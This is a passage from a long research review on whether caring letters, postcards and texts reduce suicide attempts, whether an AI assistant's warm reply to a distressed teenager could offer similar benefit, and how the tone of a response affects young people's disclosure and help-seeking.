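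Email has shown less benefit. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2020) reports a trial of 1,318 psychiatric inpatients, some of whom received 13 caring emails over two years. There were 10 deaths from any cause in the email group, including three suicides, and 14 in the usual-care group. These numbers are too small to confirm or rule out an effect on deaths.

*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, published in 2024, is by far the largest study, covering 102,709 veterans who had contacted a crisis line. It found no association between caring letters and suicide attempts. Veterans who were sent letters used more outpatient and inpatient mental health care, and it made no difference whether a clinician or another veteran had signed them. The trial randomized veterans between those two signatures, not between letters and no letters, so the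 comparison with no letters is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, though a large benefit would have been hard to miss.

MDedge's *What Effect Can Caring Message Intervention Have* describes an analysis of letters to veterans with much the same result. The letters were not associated with deaths or suicide-related events, but veterans who received them used outpatient services more, whether or not they had signs of high psychiatric risk. Motto had seen something similar on a small scale, when some patients who were embarrassed at having refused care earlier asked the letter-writer to help them return to it. The greater use of care is one of the more useful findings about caring contacts, because getting a teenager who confides in an assistant to a human helper may matter more than comforting them.

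### Trials that found no benefit

Several other trials of postcards and phone calls found no benefit. *Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) compared 373 people who received a crisis postcard on top of case management with 388 who had case management alone. The postcard did not significantly reduce further attempts over six months. It may have added little because both groups already had a case manager.

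*ALGOS* describes a more elaborate system that French researchers tested. Staff telephoned people after a suicide attempt, then sent monthly postcards to anyone who could not be reached, refused further care or seemed to be in difficulty. Each card carried the patient's name, the enrolling doctor's signature and a number to call. The trial had almost a thousand participants and did not show a clear benefit. In an earlier French trial of single phone calls, a call one month after discharge seemed to reduce further attempts, but a call at three months did not.

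*Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* (Milner et al., 2016) lists a small pilot trial in Manchester in which people who received an information leaflet, phone calls and letters had significantly more repeat self-harm than those who did not. The Manchester researchers suggested that the contact might have made people readier to go to hospital, which would increase recorded episodes but not self-harm itself. That is possible, but it is also a convenient explanation. Trials that rely on hospital records could likewise show a false benefit if contact made people less likely to go to hospital after harming themselves.

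### What the trials show when combined

*Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, a meta-analysis by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, combined the results of six randomised trials of caring contacts alone, giving more weight to the more precise trials. The trials had 6,218 participants in four countries. The results are risk ratios, which divide the share of people with an outcome in the group sent messages by the share in the comparison group, so a ratio below 1 favours the messages. Across outcomes and lengths of follow-up, the combined ratios ranged from 0.57 to 1.29, and most were below 1.

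Skopp and colleagues found that caring contacts had a protective effect against suicide attempts one year after the start of a trial. The one-year data on deaths by suicide, and on emergency visits and hospital admissions, were compatible with either a decrease or an increase. Britton, Berrouiguet and colleagues (2022), in *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*, note that two of the trials had found fewer suicides at two years and one had found more. They suspect that if caring contacts prevent deaths at all, they do so mainly in particular groups, such as Motto's patients who had refused further treatment.

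The largest recent review, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), covers 36 randomised trials in adults who had attempted suicide. The trials tested caring contacts and other brief interventions, including phone follow-up, safety planning and short courses of therapy. The odds ratio for another attempt was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95) across the 23 trials that could be combined for this outcome. The average follow-up was ten months. Leaving out any single trial kept the estimate between 0.68 and 0.78. Suicidal thoughts also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and this effect shrank with time.

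The 0.72 mostly reflects interventions other than kind messages, so it doesn't prove that such messages prevent suicide attempts. Seventeen of the 36 trials tested brief psychotherapy, with an average of about five sessions of 80 minutes, and only 11 tested remote contacts such as letters, postcards and phone calls. The review doesn't include the San Francisco, Newcastle, Tehran or US military text trials, most likely because their participants were too young for it or had not all made an attempt. The 0.72 is therefore mostly independent of those trials.

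Homan and colleagues calculated separate odds ratios for brief therapy (0.75, interval 0.49 to 1.14) and for combinations of therapy and contact (0.96, interval 0.28 to 3.32), but not for the effect of remote contacts on attempts. Their summary table marks most of the 11 remote-contact trials as not effective. This is weaker evidence against remote contact than it seems, because many of the trials were small and one of the unsuccessful ones compared phone calls with face-to-face follow-up, which is hard to outperform.

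Publication bias may also make the evidence look too favourable, because small trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal. To check for this, researchers can plot each trial's result against its precision. Without bias, the small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If one side looks too empty, a method called trim and fill adds imaginary trials that mirror those on the fuller side and recalculates the average. Here the method added four trials, and the odds ratio rose to 0.84. The interval, from 0.61 to 1.15, includes 1, so the effect was no longer statistically significant.

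Homan and colleagues have little confidence in the correction. Trim and fill is unreliable when trials differ a lot for other reasons, and these did: 57% of the variation between their results was beyond what chance would produce. Another test found no clear sign that small trials were missing. Both the corrected and uncorrected estimates are inexact, and the true average effect could well lie between them.

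Homan and colleagues judged 7 of the 36 trials to be at low risk of bias, 22 to raise some concerns and 7 to be at high risk. In their abstract, they rate the evidence on re-attempts as of moderate certainty, but in the main text they rate the certainty for all outcomes as low to very low.

The review also found no reliable sign that brief interventions and contacts lead people into mental health care. The odds ratio was 2.25, but it came from six trials, its interval ran from 0.71 to 7.17, and correcting for missing trials reduced it to 1.09. Britton and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis which found that more people went on to further care after single-session interventions with follow-up, and the results from the letters to veterans also suggest an increase. The findings probably differ because few trials measured this outcome.

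The best evidence since Motto on deaths comes from a World Health Organization trial of 1,867 people in five countries who had attempted suicide. Britton and colleagues report that those who received an hour-long information session and a series of follow-up contacts were significantly less likely to die over the next 18 months. Homan and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, and it included far more personal contact than a postcard does.

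### How many people would have to receive help

The number of people an intervention helps depends on the baseline risk as well as the odds ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in 100 people would make another attempt without any intervention, which is odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 0.72 lowers the odds to 0.18, or about 15 in 100 people (0.18/1.18). That is 4.7 fewer people per 100, or one fewer for every 21 reached. The corrected odds ratio of 0.84 lowers the odds to 0.21, or about 17 in 100 people, which is one fewer for every 38 reached.

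| Odds ratio | People who re-attempt, per 100 | People reached for each one who avoids a re-attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no effect) | 20 | |
| 0.72 (main estimate) | 15 | 21 |
| 0.54 (favourable end of its interval) | 12 | 12 |
| 0.95 (unfavourable end of its interval) | 19 | 124 |
| 0.84 (corrected estimate) | 17 | 38 |
| 1.15 (unfavourable end of its interval) | 22 | None; about two more re-attempt |

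One fewer person attempting suicide for every 21 reached would be a very good return on a cheap postcard, and even one for every 124 might be worth the money. But the benefit depends heavily on how likely people are to attempt suicide without the contact. If 5 in 100 would do so, about the rate in the Tehran control group, an odds ratio of 0.72 would mean one fewer person attempting suicide for every 74 reached. Most young people who tell an assistant that they are sad or stressed are at much lower risk than adults who have just left hospital after an attempt. Even if warm messages worked equally well for them, far more of them would have to receive one to prevent a single attempt.

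### Evidence on people under 18

The review by Homan and colleagues included only trials of adults. The Newcastle trial accepted people from the age of 16 and the Tehran trial accepted people over 12, but the Tehran participants were 24 on average, and neither team published separate results for minors. So the trials with the best-known positive results can't show whether caring contacts work for minors.

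Jo Robinson and colleagues in Melbourne published a trial of postcards for young people in 2012. The 165 participants were aged 15 to 24 and had a history of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or other self-harm. All had sought help from a specialist youth mental health service but had not met its criteria for treatment, so they closely resemble young people who want help and can't easily get it. The postcard group received one card a month for a year. The cards went a little beyond expressing concern, encouraging recipients to look after themselves and suggesting ways to cope. Many recipients liked the cards and used the suggestions, but the researchers found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour. With so few participants, they could have detected only a large effect.

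The most striking result in adolescents comes from the Youth-Nominated Support Team, a programme that Cheryl King and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested with 448 suicidal adolescents aged 13 to 17 in psychiatric hospital. Each adolescent in the programme nominated caring adults they already knew, such as relatives or teachers. Staff explained the adolescent's difficulties and treatment to these adults and phoned them every week for three months, while the adults stayed in regular touch with the adolescent.

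King and colleagues published the first results in 2009, and they were modest. Among adolescents who had made more than one previous attempt, suicidal thoughts fell faster in the programme than with usual treatment, but the difference soon disappeared. The programme had no clear effect on further attempts. Ten years later the researchers checked national death records, 11 to 14 years after the adolescents had entered the trial. Two adolescents in the programme had died, compared with 13 who had received only usual treatment. The risk of death was 6.6 times as high in the usual-treatment group, with a confidence interval from about 1.5 to 29.

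That effect is uncertain because the analysis counted deaths from all causes, only 15 people died, and the researchers had not designed the trial to measure deaths. It is also hard to see how the programme could have such a large effect a decade later when it had so little effect on suicide attempts at the time. If the effect is real, three months of support from ordinary adults prevented more deaths than almost any psychiatric treatment. The trial is still the best evidence that supportive contact might protect suicidal adolescents. It supports the first premise but provides little evidence for the second, because the support came from adults who could visit in person.

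Some American hospitals now send caring text messages to adolescents after discharge. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* describes one such programme. To explain why the programme was developed, the paper cites studies in which 42% of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment after leaving hospital, and 25% never attended one. The paper covers how to write the messages and run the service, but the study was not designed to show whether the texts prevent suicidal behaviour.

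Research with students is also inconclusive. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* describes a project that added caring texts to a safety-planning app originally designed for adolescents. It reports user feedback and describes the wider evidence on caring contacts as mixed for deaths and hospital visits, with some sign of fewer self-reported suicide attempts after a year.

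A few trials that include minors are finished or under way. The largest is SPARC, which ClinicalTrialsFind's *Suicide Prevention Among Recipients of Care* lists as completed, with 1,520 adolescents and adults in Idaho. All of them made a safety plan, then one group received follow-up phone calls from a crisis line and the other received caring texts. The main results do not appear to have been published in a journal yet. They will show which kind of follow-up works better, but not whether caring texts are better than no follow-up, because the trial had no group without it.

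Research on adolescents is at an earlier stage. Tundra Space's *Caring Texts for Adolescents to Reduce Suicide Risk* lists a pilot study, due to finish in August 2028, of 56 people aged 12 to 17 who have visited an emergency department. A study of that size can show whether adolescents like the texts and keep reading them, but it is far too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts. Washington University in St. Louis' *Caring Contacts to Prevent Youth Suicide after an Emergency Department Visit* describes interviews and a similar pilot as preparation for a full-scale trial, which is still only planned.

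SPRING, also in Idaho, is the trial most likely to produce useful results soon. It compares usual care with one-way caring texts and with two-way texts, which recipients can answer. The researchers expect both kinds of text to do better than usual care and the two-way texts to do best, according to *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care*, a page from the trial's funder, the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. Veeva's *Comparing Suicide Prevention Interventions to Guide Follow-up Care* lists an enrolment of 854 people aged 12 and over. St. Luke's, the health system running the trial, expected follow-up to continue through 2026. SPRING will be too small to give a clear answer for minors alone unless a good share of the participants are adolescents.

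## Why caring contact might work, and whether a machine can supply it

Nobody has established why caring contacts work, if they do, so it is hard to say whether a machine could have the same effect. A program could remind people where to get help, but it would be a poor substitute for a person who remembered them.

Wright, Evanson and colleagues note in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* (2025) that researchers often credit the messages with making people feel connected, but that nobody has formally tested this. They are running a trial with 510 American veterans and service members partly to test it, and expect to publish the results in winter 2027.

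### How caring contact might protect people

Much of the thinking about caring contacts starts from the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005. According to the theory, people come to want to die when they feel both thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness and see no prospect of either changing. Thwarted belongingness is the feeling of being cut off from other people. *Cultural attributes of suicidal ideation among older immigrants* divides it into loneliness and a lack of relationships in which people care for each other. Perceived burdensomeness is a person's belief that they are a burden on others, and that others would be better off without them. Under the theory, people who want to die attempt suicide only if they also have a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain.

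The 15-year-old's "Nobody would even notice" expresses thwarted belongingness. It also comes close to burdensomeness, because it implies that the teenager is expendable. A message from someone who didn't have to write it is evidence against both beliefs.

The theory has only partial support among adolescents. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* (Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 studies of it. Among young people in psychiatric care, feeling like a burden was linked to suicidal thoughts more consistently than feeling cut off was. Results were mixed among adolescents in the general population. Belonging within the family was linked more consistently to suicide risk than belonging among friends. No study had tested the whole theory. Many studies measured everything at a single point in time, so they can't show whether feeling like a burden leads to suicidal thoughts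 or follows from them.

The weaker results for belongingness may mean that contact alone is not enough, since a teenager can live with many people and still not feel accepted by them. *Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* (2026) suggests that feeling accepted, recognised and valued in their relationships is what counts for people.

In *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes*, Law, Rogers and colleagues (2026) sent caring texts to 30 adults for three months. To track these feelings, they also sent short surveys three times a day for one week each month. When participants felt more of a burden than usual, they tended to have a stronger wish to die. The correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between feeling trapped and the wish to die was 0.26.

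The pilot found no significant link between feeling that one matters to others and the wish to die. This is awkward because that is the feeling a caring message seems most likely to change. But participants answered those questions at most once a day, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which could have hidden a link. Only 20 people completed any of the surveys. The pilot also had no group without texts, so it can't show that the messages changed anything.

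*Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations*, a review by Milner and colleagues, covers 20 papers on trials of letters, postcards, phone calls and emergency cards, and records how each research team explained its results. Of the 16 papers that offered an explanation, nine suggested social support, meaning that recipients felt connected and listened to. Eight suggested what the review calls suicide prevention literacy, which includes knowing what help exists and how to get it. The Newcastle postcard team also suggested that participants had learned other ways of coping.

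These counts show what researchers believe, not necessarily what happened to the participants. Few teams measured any mechanism, and some may have thought of their explanation after seeing the results. Milner and colleagues judged social support and knowledge of help to be the most likely mechanisms, partly because of other research. One study they cite found that people hospitalized after a suicide attempt were less likely to make another within a year if they felt closer to family and friends. That finding supports the value of close relationships, but a postcard from a hospital is a much weaker connection.

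Being remembered by someone is narrower than social support and may be closer to what a postcard provides. *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt*, a New Zealand study, describes the essential element of a caring contact as brief, caring language that shows the sender is aware of the patient. In *Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour*, researchers interviewed New Zealanders who had received seven texts after an emergency department visit and found that they felt connected to the care behind the messages. Interviews like these show that recipients value being remembered, without showing that this protects them.

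Trials of emergency cards come closest to testing whether knowing where to find help is enough. The cards told patients how to get help in a crisis and usually involved no further contact. In the largest trial that Milner and colleagues list, with 827 people in Britain, repeat self-harm was somewhat more common among those who received a card. In two smaller trials, one with 212 people and one with 105 adolescents, it was somewhat less common. None of these differences was statistically significant. The adolescents could use their card to readmit themselves to hospital, and none of those who did harmed themselves again. However, young people who ask for help in a crisis may be at lower risk anyway.

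A caring message may work by persuading people that a service would welcome them back, which would fit the increase in outpatient care among veterans who received letters. Milner and colleagues cite research in which suicidal people knew about as much about mental health problems and treatment as anyone else, so lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle to seeking help.

### An assistant's reply compared with a caring contact

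An assistant's reply shares some features with a caring contact, but not the ones that would show a person that someone remembered them.

| Feature | Caring contact | Assistant's reply | Similar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | A person, usually from a service the recipient knows | A program | No |
| Who makes contact | The sender, unprompted | The user | No |
| Timing | Spaced over months, whatever the recipient's mood | Within seconds, often at the worst moment | No |
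| Demands | None | Few, though reply C asks two questions | Mostly |
| Expression of concern | Yes | Possible, as in reply C | Yes |
| Knowledge of the recipient | At least their name and that they were in crisis | Whatever the user has written, plus any stored memory | Partly |
| If the recipient writes back | A person answers, often only in office hours | The program answers at any hour | Partly |
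| Route to help | Often an offer of contact with the service | Possible, as in reply C | Yes |

The most important difference is who initiates contact. A person who receives an unexpected postcard can infer that someone thought of them, whereas an assistant writes because the user wrote first. A developer could program it to check in a week later, but the user would know that it does this for everyone and might take the message for an attempt to win back a customer. Even with human senders, Wright and colleagues vary the day and time of their texts so that they don't look mechanical or like spam.

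A person's part in caring contact can be fairly small. The team at Wright's university uses software that stores and schedules messages in advance. In the pilot by Law and colleagues, the texts came from "Your Care Team" rather than a named person. Earlier work by the same team found that the sender can be a layperson with no clinical training. But Wright and colleagues insist that a person choose the messages and answer each reply, and they state that caring contacts are "not designed as an automated intervention". It is unclear how aware of that person a recipient needs to be.

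An assistant has an advantage in timing because it can respond while a teenager is deciding what to do, whereas Wright's staff answer texts during business hours and tell participants that they cannot provide crisis services. In timing, an assistant's reply is more like a crisis-line conversation than a postcard, so postcard trials are weak evidence for or against its effectiveness.

People also can't burden a machine by confiding in it. Some of the young people Hopelab interviewed went to AI because their friends had troubles of their own, and a teenager who feels like a burden may tell an assistant what they would hide from their mother. But the teenager may still be convinced that their mother would be better off without them, and may even take the relief of talking to a machine as confirmation. An assistant can't easily supply reciprocal care either, because the user has no real way to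 look after it. It could probably do more about both problems by helping the teenager talk to their mother than by being good company itself.

### Experiments on empathy from AI

Researchers have repeatedly found that people rate AI-written sympathy highly but value it less when they think a machine wrote it. In a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but any reply made them feel less heard if it was labelled as AI-written. The two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025).

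Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences and rated the compassion of replies by GPT-4 and by humans. In two of the experiments, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4's replies scored higher in all four experiments, and their lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. Telling raters who had written each reply cut the lead by more than half.

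In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a situation in three studies and described their own in the fourth. Each time, they chose whether to get a reply from a human or an AI, and received the kind they chose. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher.

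| Experiment | Who wrote the human replies | Did raters know the source? | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 2 | Members of the public, selected for compassion | No | 0.65 points out of 5 |
| Same experiment | Same | Yes | 0.27 out of 5 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | No | 0.83 out of 5 |
| Same experiment | Same | Yes | 0.38 out of 5 |
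| Wenger and colleagues, study 2 | Student research assistants | Yes | 0.83 out of 7 |
| Wenger and colleagues, study 3 | Selected members of the public and crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 0.18 out of 7 |
| Wenger and colleagues, study 4 (own experiences) | Strangers recruited online | Yes | 0.26 out of 7 |

These results support the second premise less strongly than they seem to. The human writers were all strangers, and the crisis-line volunteers had trained for phone calls, not for writing a single short message. The raters in the Toronto experiments were onlookers. In the choice experiments, people rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one, so the ratings may partly reflect that they were well disposed towards AI at the time. When the human replies were good, the AI's replies did not reliably feel more authentic or make people feel more connected to the writer. Those qualities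 matter most if caring contact works through connection.

Some critics of AI empathy argue that human sympathy is valuable because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they are worth the trouble. Wenger and colleagues found that participants felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken effort. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, even though producing kind words takes it almost no effort. This result is hard to interpret because participants may have been judging the length and polish of the text, or answering as if the AI were a person.

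*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote the replies and the researchers varied only who participants thought had written them. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also valued replies credited to a human somewhat less when they suspected that AI had helped.

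The penalty for an AI label is usually modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labeled as coming from a human than when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled "human + AI" scored no higher than advice labeled as AI alone. The penalty does not always appear. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice regardless of how it was labeled.

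People who use chatbots seem to have mixed attitudes toward chatbots' empathy. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded this empathy as simulated, and most thought it lacked caring and shared feeling. But they didn't dismiss it entirely, and one participant described persuading themselves that it was real because that was more comforting.

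The study closest to the 15-year-old's situation is small and less favourable to AI. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* (Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten people aged 13 to 28, two of them adolescents, who had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most disliked the idea of caring messages that an AI drafted and their care team approved. One said that finding out a message came from AI would be like meeting "a cutout instead of having a real human being talk to you", and asked how much more alone a person could feel.

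These participants were imagining a machine replacing a clinician they knew, which would be a loss. A teenager who opens an assistant at night expects a machine and may have nobody else to compare it with. The interviews are therefore strong evidence against using AI to imitate caring contacts, but weaker evidence against a warm reply from an assistant that is open about being an AI. They don't support a cold reply either. Whenever one participant reported suicidal thoughts on a survey, they received an automatic message with a number to call, much like reply B. They found it unhelpful because it felt automated.

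AI could also help a person write the messages. *Human 2.0?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people replying to others in distress received suggestions from an AI as they wrote. Their replies became more empathic, especially among those who had found replying difficult. A real person would still be the sender, but the findings on suspected AI help suggest that recipients might value the messages less if they knew an AI had helped.

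### Chatbots' effects on distress and suicidal thoughts

High ratings for a reply don't show that it makes anyone safer. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published the best-known evidence that a chatbot might make people safer, a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said that Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. They volunteered this without being asked directly, so the true number may have been higher.

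Even so, the survey can't show that the app prevented any deaths. It had no comparison group, and people are often wrong about what got them through a crisis. It also reached only people who were using the app, so anyone who had felt worse and deleted it was much less likely to take part, and anyone who had died could not. If the students were right about the app, their reports support something closer to reply D than to reply C, because Replika presents itself as a friend or partner.

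The strongest trial of a mental health chatbot so far tested Therabot, a generative AI program that a team at Dartmouth College trained to deliver therapy. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues, who published the results in 2025, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Participants also reported a bond with the program about as strong as patients typically report with human therapists.

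That is a large improvement, but the trial doesn't isolate warmth. Therabot used established therapy techniques, and people on a waiting list get neither attention nor a reason to expect to feel better. The trial also excluded people at active risk of suicide, which is usual in such trials but leaves out the group that matters most here. Some participants expressed suicidal thoughts anyway. Staff monitoring the conversations stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 more times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. A teenager using a general-purpose assistant at home has no such staff monitoring the conversation.

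Neither study included anyone under 18. In 2022, Ginger Nicol and colleagues tested a scripted chatbot with 17 depressed adolescents aged 13 to 17. The study showed that teenagers will use such a program, but it was too small to show much else.

### Which part of the benefit could transfer

An assistant could plausibly make a teenager feel heard in a bad moment and direct them to human help. It is much less likely to make them feel that somebody remembered them. This weakens the second premise, because being remembered is the main difference between a caring contact and an emergency card, and the cards on their own have not reliably reduced self-harm. But an assistant can do more than a card, such as helping a teenager work out what to say to a parent and staying in the conversation while they go and say it.

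A trial could test whether a machine can supply caring contact by dividing people who have just left hospital after a suicidal crisis into three groups. One would receive no messages. Another would receive caring texts from a person, who would answer any replies. The third would receive texts from the same set, but a program would choose them and answer replies. It would tell recipients that it was a program, and staff would watch for signs of danger.

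Suicide attempts would be a difficult outcome to use in a trial. Suppose that 10% of people would make an attempt without messages and 7.5% with texts from a person. A trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the program delivered half the benefit, so that 8.75% made an attempt, a trial would need about 7,500 people in each group to distinguish it from the human sender. A first trial could more realistically measure whether people felt less of a burden and whether they told anyone how they were feeling. If the program's texts did no better than no messages on both measures, that would be strong evidence against the second premise for caring contact. A warm reply in the middle of a crisis would still need a separate trial, because there the user starts the conversation.

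## How the tone of a reply affects disclosure and help-seeking

The argument's third premise is that a colder reply makes a young person less likely to say more or to seek help. Studies of parents, clinicians and crisis lines fairly consistently link a concerned response with people saying more, but it is much less clear whether tone changes how many people go on to get help. Nobody seems to have tested either effect by giving distressed young people a warm or a cold reply from an AI assistant.

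### Why adolescents hide suicidal thoughts

Adolescents often hide suicidal thoughts even from people they are close to. *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) surveyed 154 Americans aged 13 to 17, recruited through Instagram advertisements, who had thought about suicide at some point. The survey was anonymous and did not require a parent's consent, so it could reach adolescents who were hiding these thoughts from their parents. It found that 28% had told no relative, friend or partner. The researchers left out 30 adolescents who had told everyone in their lives, and including them would lower the share to about 23%.

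Each adolescent picked the person they confided in most but had not told about their suicidal thoughts, then rated possible reasons for not telling them from 0 to 4. Self-reliance had the highest average rating (2.64), followed by fear of a negative reaction (2.41). Not wanting anyone to intervene averaged 1.49. The adolescents who had told nobody had more frequent suicidal thoughts than the others, yet felt closer to the person they had picked. So adolescents can stay silent even in close relationships, and some of them may have been trying to protect someone they loved.

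Some young people don't disclose suicidal thoughts even when they are seeing a mental health professional. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (*Non-disclosing youth*, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year and had seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts, most commonly because they worried that what they said would not stay confidential.

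Young people who had a better relationship with their therapist were more likely to have disclosed to them. Each extra point on the relationship scale, which runs from 19 to 114, was associated with 4% higher odds of disclosure, so a difference of one standard deviation (about 18 points) corresponds to roughly double the odds (1.04¹⁸ ≈ 2). The survey can't show whether the better relationship came before the disclosure, since telling a therapist and getting a kind response would also improve the relationship.

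Many of the fears about disclosure concern what happens afterwards. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* reviews earlier research in which adolescents worried about shame, rejection and being a burden, but also about their parents finding out and about going to hospital. In *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a study of people who had talked to a GP about suicide, one participant described "losing control", because the GP could then call a crisis team or a relative.

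A warm reply could ease the fear of judgement, but it would do little about the fear of losing control, which depends on who else will find out. If the 15-year-old's assistant replies kindly but doesn't say whether it will alert anyone, the teenager may still hold back. The third premise therefore applies to only some of the reasons teenagers stay silent.

### How people react to the first response

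Rheinberger, Mahony and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses*, interviewed 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 about how adults had responded to their self-harm. More than half described a parent or health professional dismissing it. Some said they then harmed themselves more severely or attempted suicide. One went to a hospital where staff told her they could offer no further treatment, and she attempted suicide later that week.

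Strong emotional reactions also caused problems. Some women had felt guilty when a parent was visibly upset, and others stopped talking after what felt like an interrogation. But a neutral response could leave them feeling lost. One woman, who felt numb much of the time, had wanted somebody to react strongly to help her work out what she was supposed to feel.

An assistant has an advantage here because it can express concern without crying or needing comfort itself. In Reply D, the companion-like one, the assistant loses this advantage by telling the teenager that their message "breaks my heart".

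The interviews rely on the memories of women who volunteered to talk about self-harm, and a person who made an attempt after a bad response may connect the two. The interviews are good evidence that a dismissive response can make people withdraw, but they can't show how often this happens or how much it adds to their risk.

Rheinberger and colleagues also describe a study in which Ammerman and McCloskey distinguished two kinds of helpful response to someone who discloses self-harm. Emotional support included listening, showing understanding and not judging. Tangible aid included encouraging the person to see a counsellor and offering to help them get medical attention. People found both helpful, but only emotional support was associated with greater willingness to disclose again. Reply B, the hotline script, is tangible aid without emotional support. If the finding applies to chatbots, a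 teenager might find the hotline number useful and still never raise the subject again.

Even when a disclosure goes well, it often doesn't lead to formal help. In a survey of over 12,000 Australians that Rheinberger and colleagues cite, most people who had self-harmed had told a relative or friend, but fewer than half had sought formal help. In a study by Hasking and colleagues, which they also cite, young people's self-harm became less severe only if they had told an adult, and they became more likely to seek help for emotional or behavioural problems only if they had told a peer. It is unknown whether telling an assistant would be more like telling an adult or a peer.

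### Which helper behaviours go with better crisis-line conversations

Crisis lines provide better evidence than memories because researchers can observe what helpers say. In the best-known studies, published in 2007, the psychologist Brian Mishara and his colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American helplines and rated the helpers' behaviour and the changes in the callers. In 1,431 crisis calls, callers did better when helpers showed empathy and respect, built a supportive rapport, and worked with them to solve the problem.

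Active listening, which includes techniques such as reflecting a caller's feelings back to them, was not related to outcomes. This counts slightly against reply C, the concerned one, which contains the phrase "It sounds as if you're in a lot of pain". An assistant can produce such sentences endlessly, but the monitored calls suggest that the technique does little unless the caller also senses empathy and respect.

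*Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), a companion paper on the same calls, found that the quality of help varied greatly between centres. That variation is useful to researchers, but the comparison was not an experiment. A helper probably finds it easier to be warm to a caller who is calming down. And since the monitors heard both sides of each call, a caller's improvement may have made the helper seem more empathetic.

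An earlier study in Quebec by Mishara and Marc Daigle gives some support to mixing directive and non-directive styles. The helpers were fairly directive overall, and callers' depression eased more when a larger share of the responses were accepting and non-directive. The urgency of the crisis also eased more with a larger share of these responses, but only among people who were not chronic callers. Later research on calls and chats has not settled whether listening or problem-solving helps more.

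How much the calls help is also uncertain. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres and found that they became significantly less suicidal during the call. But only 35% took part in the follow-up, and the study had no comparison group. Such limitations are typical of the field. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that measured outcomes some time after the contact. Only one was a randomised trial, and only one looked exclusively at adolescents.

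A caller who dislikes the helper's manner can hang up, and a teenager can close an app even more easily. In *Put your personality into the call*, Australian men said they wanted warmth and authenticity from the start, and some who did not get it had left without the support they were looking for.

### Text conversations with young people

In *Youth supporting youth online*, Boonstra, Simons and colleagues (2026) analysed 26 text chats, the closest human equivalent to a chatbot conversation. The chats came from @ease, a Dutch service where trained peer counsellors talk anonymously with people aged 12 to 25. Eleven of the 26 users were 12 to 15. The researchers classified each of 623 user messages as either open and engaged or closed and dismissive, then compared it with the counsellor's previous message. They classified 67.9% of the messages as open.

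| What the counsellor had just done | Odds ratio for an open reply | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathised or affirmed, nothing else | 4.13 | 1.53 to 11.16 |
| Asked a closed question | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Empathised and asked a closed question | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Gave advice | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.61 |
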